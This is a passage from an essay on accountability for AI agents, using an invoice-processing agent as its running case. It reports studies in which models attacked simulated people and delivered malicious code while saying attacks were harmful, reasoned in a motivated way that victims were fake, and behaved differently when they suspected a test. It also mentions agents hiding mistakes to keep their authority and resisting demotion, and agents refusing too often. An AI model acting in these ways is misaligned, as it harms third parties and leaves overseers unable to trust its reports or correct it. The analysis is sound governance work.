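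Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The models' reasoning would not have given reliable warning either. The models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, they sometimes gave reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues judged clearly invalid. All of these reasons favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which the researchers call a form of "motivated reasoning". Anthropic also found biased reasoning in separate incidents, along with recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. An automated reviewer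 may accept such reasoning if it reads it, which is another reason not to show the invoice agent's explanations to its reviewer.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops because an attack is difficult may go ahead when the next one is easier, just as a student who is honest only because the judge has the documents may lie to a judge who doesn't have them.

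These rates are a poor guide to how agents would behave in office work. The models were attempting hacking challenges, whereas an agent that processes invoices has no reason to attack anyone. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, but they also suspected more often that the researchers were testing their alignment, which may explain some of the improvement.

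People also break rules they can recite, and a student who passes an ethics exam can still mislead a judge. The student practice scheme accounts for this by adding supervision and the threat to the student's career. An agent is supervised but has no career at risk, so its correct answers about the rules should carry less weight than a student's.

### Borrowing from agency law

Agency law requires human agents to do much of what an operator wants from software. They must follow lawful instructions, stay within their authority and act loyally. When instructions are unclear, they must interpret them as the person who gave them (the principal) would reasonably want, and sometimes ask for clarification.

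The company could write all of this into the invoice agent's instructions. That would give the company a clear standard for judging the agent's work, but no new way to make the agent meet it. Kolt accepts this and considers closer monitoring only a partial answer, because people cannot easily check work that is faster or more skilled than their own, and AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

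The rules about principals are more useful. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, makes a principal liable for harm caused by carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. A similar rule for AI would make a company liable if harm resulted because it skipped its tests or sent Pritchard more approval requests than anyone could read.

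Kolt warns that other parts of agency law could make matters worse. If a principal's liability depends on how much control it has over the agent, an operator could reduce its liability by supervising less. Liability could instead depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A court could consider, for example, who had the safety test results and who had the power to change the agent.

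Negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. This seems less of a problem for an agent with a narrow job. The company can foresee that some payments will go to the wrong place, even if it cannot foresee how its agent will misread an invoice.

Another question is how careful an agent's work must be. If the law held specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to firms with fewer resources. It is reasonable to expect an agent handling invoices to be as careful as a competent clerk. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

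### Building agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* relies more on the agent's design. It contrasts two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" serves its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal too much harm, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A law-following agent refuses to break the law even when the principal would gain and nobody would find out.

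The case for the proposal is strongest in government. A ruler who wants something illegal done currently has to find officials willing to do it, and AI agents that follow illegal orders would remove that obstacle. Legal immunities often protect governments from lawsuits, so the threat of paying damages is a weak deterrent. For such high-stakes work, *Law-Following AI* suggests that anyone who wants to deploy an agent should first have to show that it follows the law.

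For the invoice agent, the proposal would help mainly with deliberate wrongdoing. Misreading a total or paying a convincing forgery is usually a mistake rather than a crime, so an agent that obeyed every criminal law could still do both. The proposal concentrates on foundational laws, allows agents to take some legal risks, and leaves open whether ordinary business needs such a requirement.

A bigger difficulty is proving that an agent follows the law. *Law-Following AI* bases its case partly on current models' ability to read laws and reason about them. The proposal needs that ability, but Järviniemi and colleagues' results show that a model can judge an act correctly when asked and still commit it. A demonstration would therefore have to test what the agent does, and the agent might recognise the test.

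Developers' published rules have a similar weakness. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, describes how it wants its models to behave. Such a document helps operators choose a model and gives the public a standard to hold the developer to. But the developer writes the rules and judges whether its own models comply. It can also change the rules, which a lawyer facing a disciplinary hearing can't do.

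### Making someone pay

Liability works on people and companies because they care about money. It can compensate the person harmed and give operators and developers a reason to be careful. Its effect on the invoice company is easy to estimate.

The company saves £125 a day at level 3, but it loses that saving if more than about 0.18% of small payments fail, at an average loss of £200 each. Suppose each failure also costs a supplier £300 in bank charges and staff time. If the company had to pay that too, each failure would cost it £500, and the break-even rate would fall to about 0.07%. If only half the affected suppliers claimed, the rate would be about 0.1%. Liability therefore gives the company a reason to demand a better agent, but a weaker one when suppliers don't claim because they don't know what went wrong or don't want to upset a large customer.

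Several companies may have contributed to the same failure. One may have developed the model, another built the agent around it, and a third connected the agent to a bank account. Each can blame the others, or blame the agent for acting on its own. A small supplier can't be expected to investigate all of them to recover £300.

Insurance can ensure that money is available to compensate for harm, and an insurer might also supply some of the outside scrutiny that the company lacks. It could refuse to cover an agent that has no payment limits, or raise the premium after the agent fails a retest. But insurance weakens the company's incentive to be careful if the premium stays the same whatever the company does. Copies of an agent also share weaknesses, so one forged invoice that fools many of them could bring an insurer many claims at once. The insurer may respond by charging more or by excluding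 losses caused by AI agents.

### Authority as a reward

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes giving the agent itself something to gain or lose. An agent's verified record would determine its resources, including the model it runs on, its computing time, its memory and its authority to use tools. A regular performance review could raise or lower these resources. Su claims only that they could influence an agent's choices as pay and promotion influence an employee's, not that agents have needs or feelings.

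A reward counts as an incentive in this scheme only if it meets three conditions. The operator must be able to set it, and the agent must be able to observe it when acting. It must depend on verified results, because an agent rewarded for claiming success would always claim it. And it must change what the agent can do or gain, so promising a bonus in the agent's instructions is not enough.

An experiment with 240 runs, two models and 60 tasks supports the last point. Mentioning incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success. Changing the agents' actual resources raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But extra computing time can improve an agent's work whether or not the agent treats it as a reward, so the improvement is not evidence that the agents were trying to earn anything.

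Su also ran a simulation in which the incentive scheme reduced the share of work that gamed the measure from 33.3% to 11.5%. The simulated agents responded to incentives because they were programmed to, and Su accepts that the simulation cannot show how large the effect would be in a real product.

Authority would be a risky reward in any case. In Su's model, the risk of an incident rises with the square of the agent's authority, so level 4 carries 16 times the risk of level 1. A cash bonus costs only the employer, but wider payment powers also put suppliers at risk. An agent that wanted to keep its authority would also have a reason to hide mistakes from audit and resist demotion. Su recognises that the design must limit incentives for self-preservation.

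Staged autonomy doesn't require the agent to want promotion. The company widens the agent's authority based on the agent's performance record, which is just as informative if the agent doesn't care about it. The invoice company should therefore leave out the idea that the agent wants promotion.

### Copying the responsible human

The best reply to the objection that an agent has no professional duties is that a court accepts a student, who has no licence to lose, mainly because a licensed lawyer has agreed to answer for the student's work.

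A company can copy much of this by naming one supervisor, obtaining that person's signed acceptance, limiting the workload and giving the supervisor power to stop the agent. It can come closer by choosing a member of a professional accountancy body. Pritchard would then have duties to an organisation that the finance director does not control, and serious misconduct could end Pritchard's career.

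An AI agent supervised under rules modeled on student practice needs more checking than a student does. A supervising attorney can ask a student what happened at a hearing and usually get an honest answer, because a lie could end the student's career. Pritchard can ask the agent why it made a payment, but should treat the answer as a lead to check against the invoice, the order and the log.

Naming a supervisor can also become an easy way to shift blame. If the company gives Pritchard 400 approvals a day and then dismisses Pritchard for missing a forgery, it is using Pritchard as a scapegoat instead of providing real supervision. Pritchard should answer only for what Pritchard had the time, information and power to control.

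### Knowing when to refuse

Making a human responsible for the agent offers little protection when that human gives the improper instruction. In the Housing Court example, the student still has a duty to the court after the supervising attorney tells them to lie. Under the ABA's Model Rules, a junior lawyer who follows orders is still bound by the rules, but is protected if they accept a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. Someone in the junior's position therefore has to judge whether the question is arguable or the answer is plainly wrong.

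Suppose the invoice company's finance director tells the agent to record £200,000 of December invoices as January costs, to make the year's profit look higher. A clerk might refuse, ask for the instruction in writing or tell the auditors. The agent might refuse too, and a law-following agent should. But the company can't count on the agent refusing, and the finance director could try different wording or another model until an agent complied.

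Software checks help only if the person giving the order can't remove them. The accounting system could assign each cost to a year by its delivery date, and send internal audit a copy of every change to the agent's instructions. Audit should report these changes to the board, because the finance director may control audit's budget. These measures would catch this fraud, but they can't cover every improper instruction, which is why professions expect their members to use judgment.

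Refusing too often also does harm. A small supplier may change its bank, its address and its invoice layout in the same month for innocent reasons. An agent that refused to process anything unusual would leave that supplier unpaid. The agent should be able to pass such cases to a clerk without penalty. The company should also keep some clerks who know the work well enough to disagree with both the agent and the finance director.

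### Who answers at the invoice company

A supplier harmed by the agent should be able to claim from a single party, and the operator is the obvious choice. Similarly, a client can hold the supervising attorney responsible without first working out what the student did wrong. The operator chose the agent, set its limits and keeps the savings. It also knows its suppliers and can correct a payment quickly. After paying the supplier, the operator can try to recover the money from a developer that shares the blame.

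Who should bear the cost in the end depends on who could have prevented the harm:

| Cause of the harm | Who should answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rare error within the agent's permitted work | Operator | It accepted the error rate in return for the savings |
| A serious fault that the developer knew about and did not disclose | Developer, at least in part | The operator could not have allowed for it |
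| A skipped retest, a missing limit or too many approvals for one person | Operator | It controlled the tests, the limits and the workload |
| A careless approval from a manageable queue | Operator, with possible discipline for the agent supervisor | The supervisor had time to check |
| An order to falsify a record | The manager who gave it, and the operator | The agent cannot take the blame for a human decision |

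If a software firm built the agent around another company's model, the two firms may need to split the developer's share. The contract should settle this in advance, because software sellers often limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid. A limit of a few thousand pounds would give the seller little financial reason to warn customers about a fault. The company using the agent should at least insist on prompt notice of known faults and on access to the old version while it investigates.

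Suppose the agent, working at level 3, sends £900 owed to one supplier to another with a similar name. The first supplier misses its payroll. The company still owes it the £900, since paying the wrong firm doesn't normally settle a debt. The company should pay that day, cover the first supplier's reasonable costs and then try to recover the mistaken payment. Pritchard is not at fault, because level 3 lets the agent send small payments without approval and software did not select this one for review.

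Responsibility for the £940 payment to the packaging firm is harder to assign. The company skipped the four weeks at level 2 and relied on an instruction when it could have built a delivery check, so it should bear most or all of the loss. The developer should share the loss only if its own tests had shown that the new version ignored such instructions more often and the developer withheld that result from customers. Pritchard approved the packaging firm as a supplier in the spring, so audit should review that decision too. If Pritchard followed the company's procedure and the firm was still approved, the company should improve the procedure.
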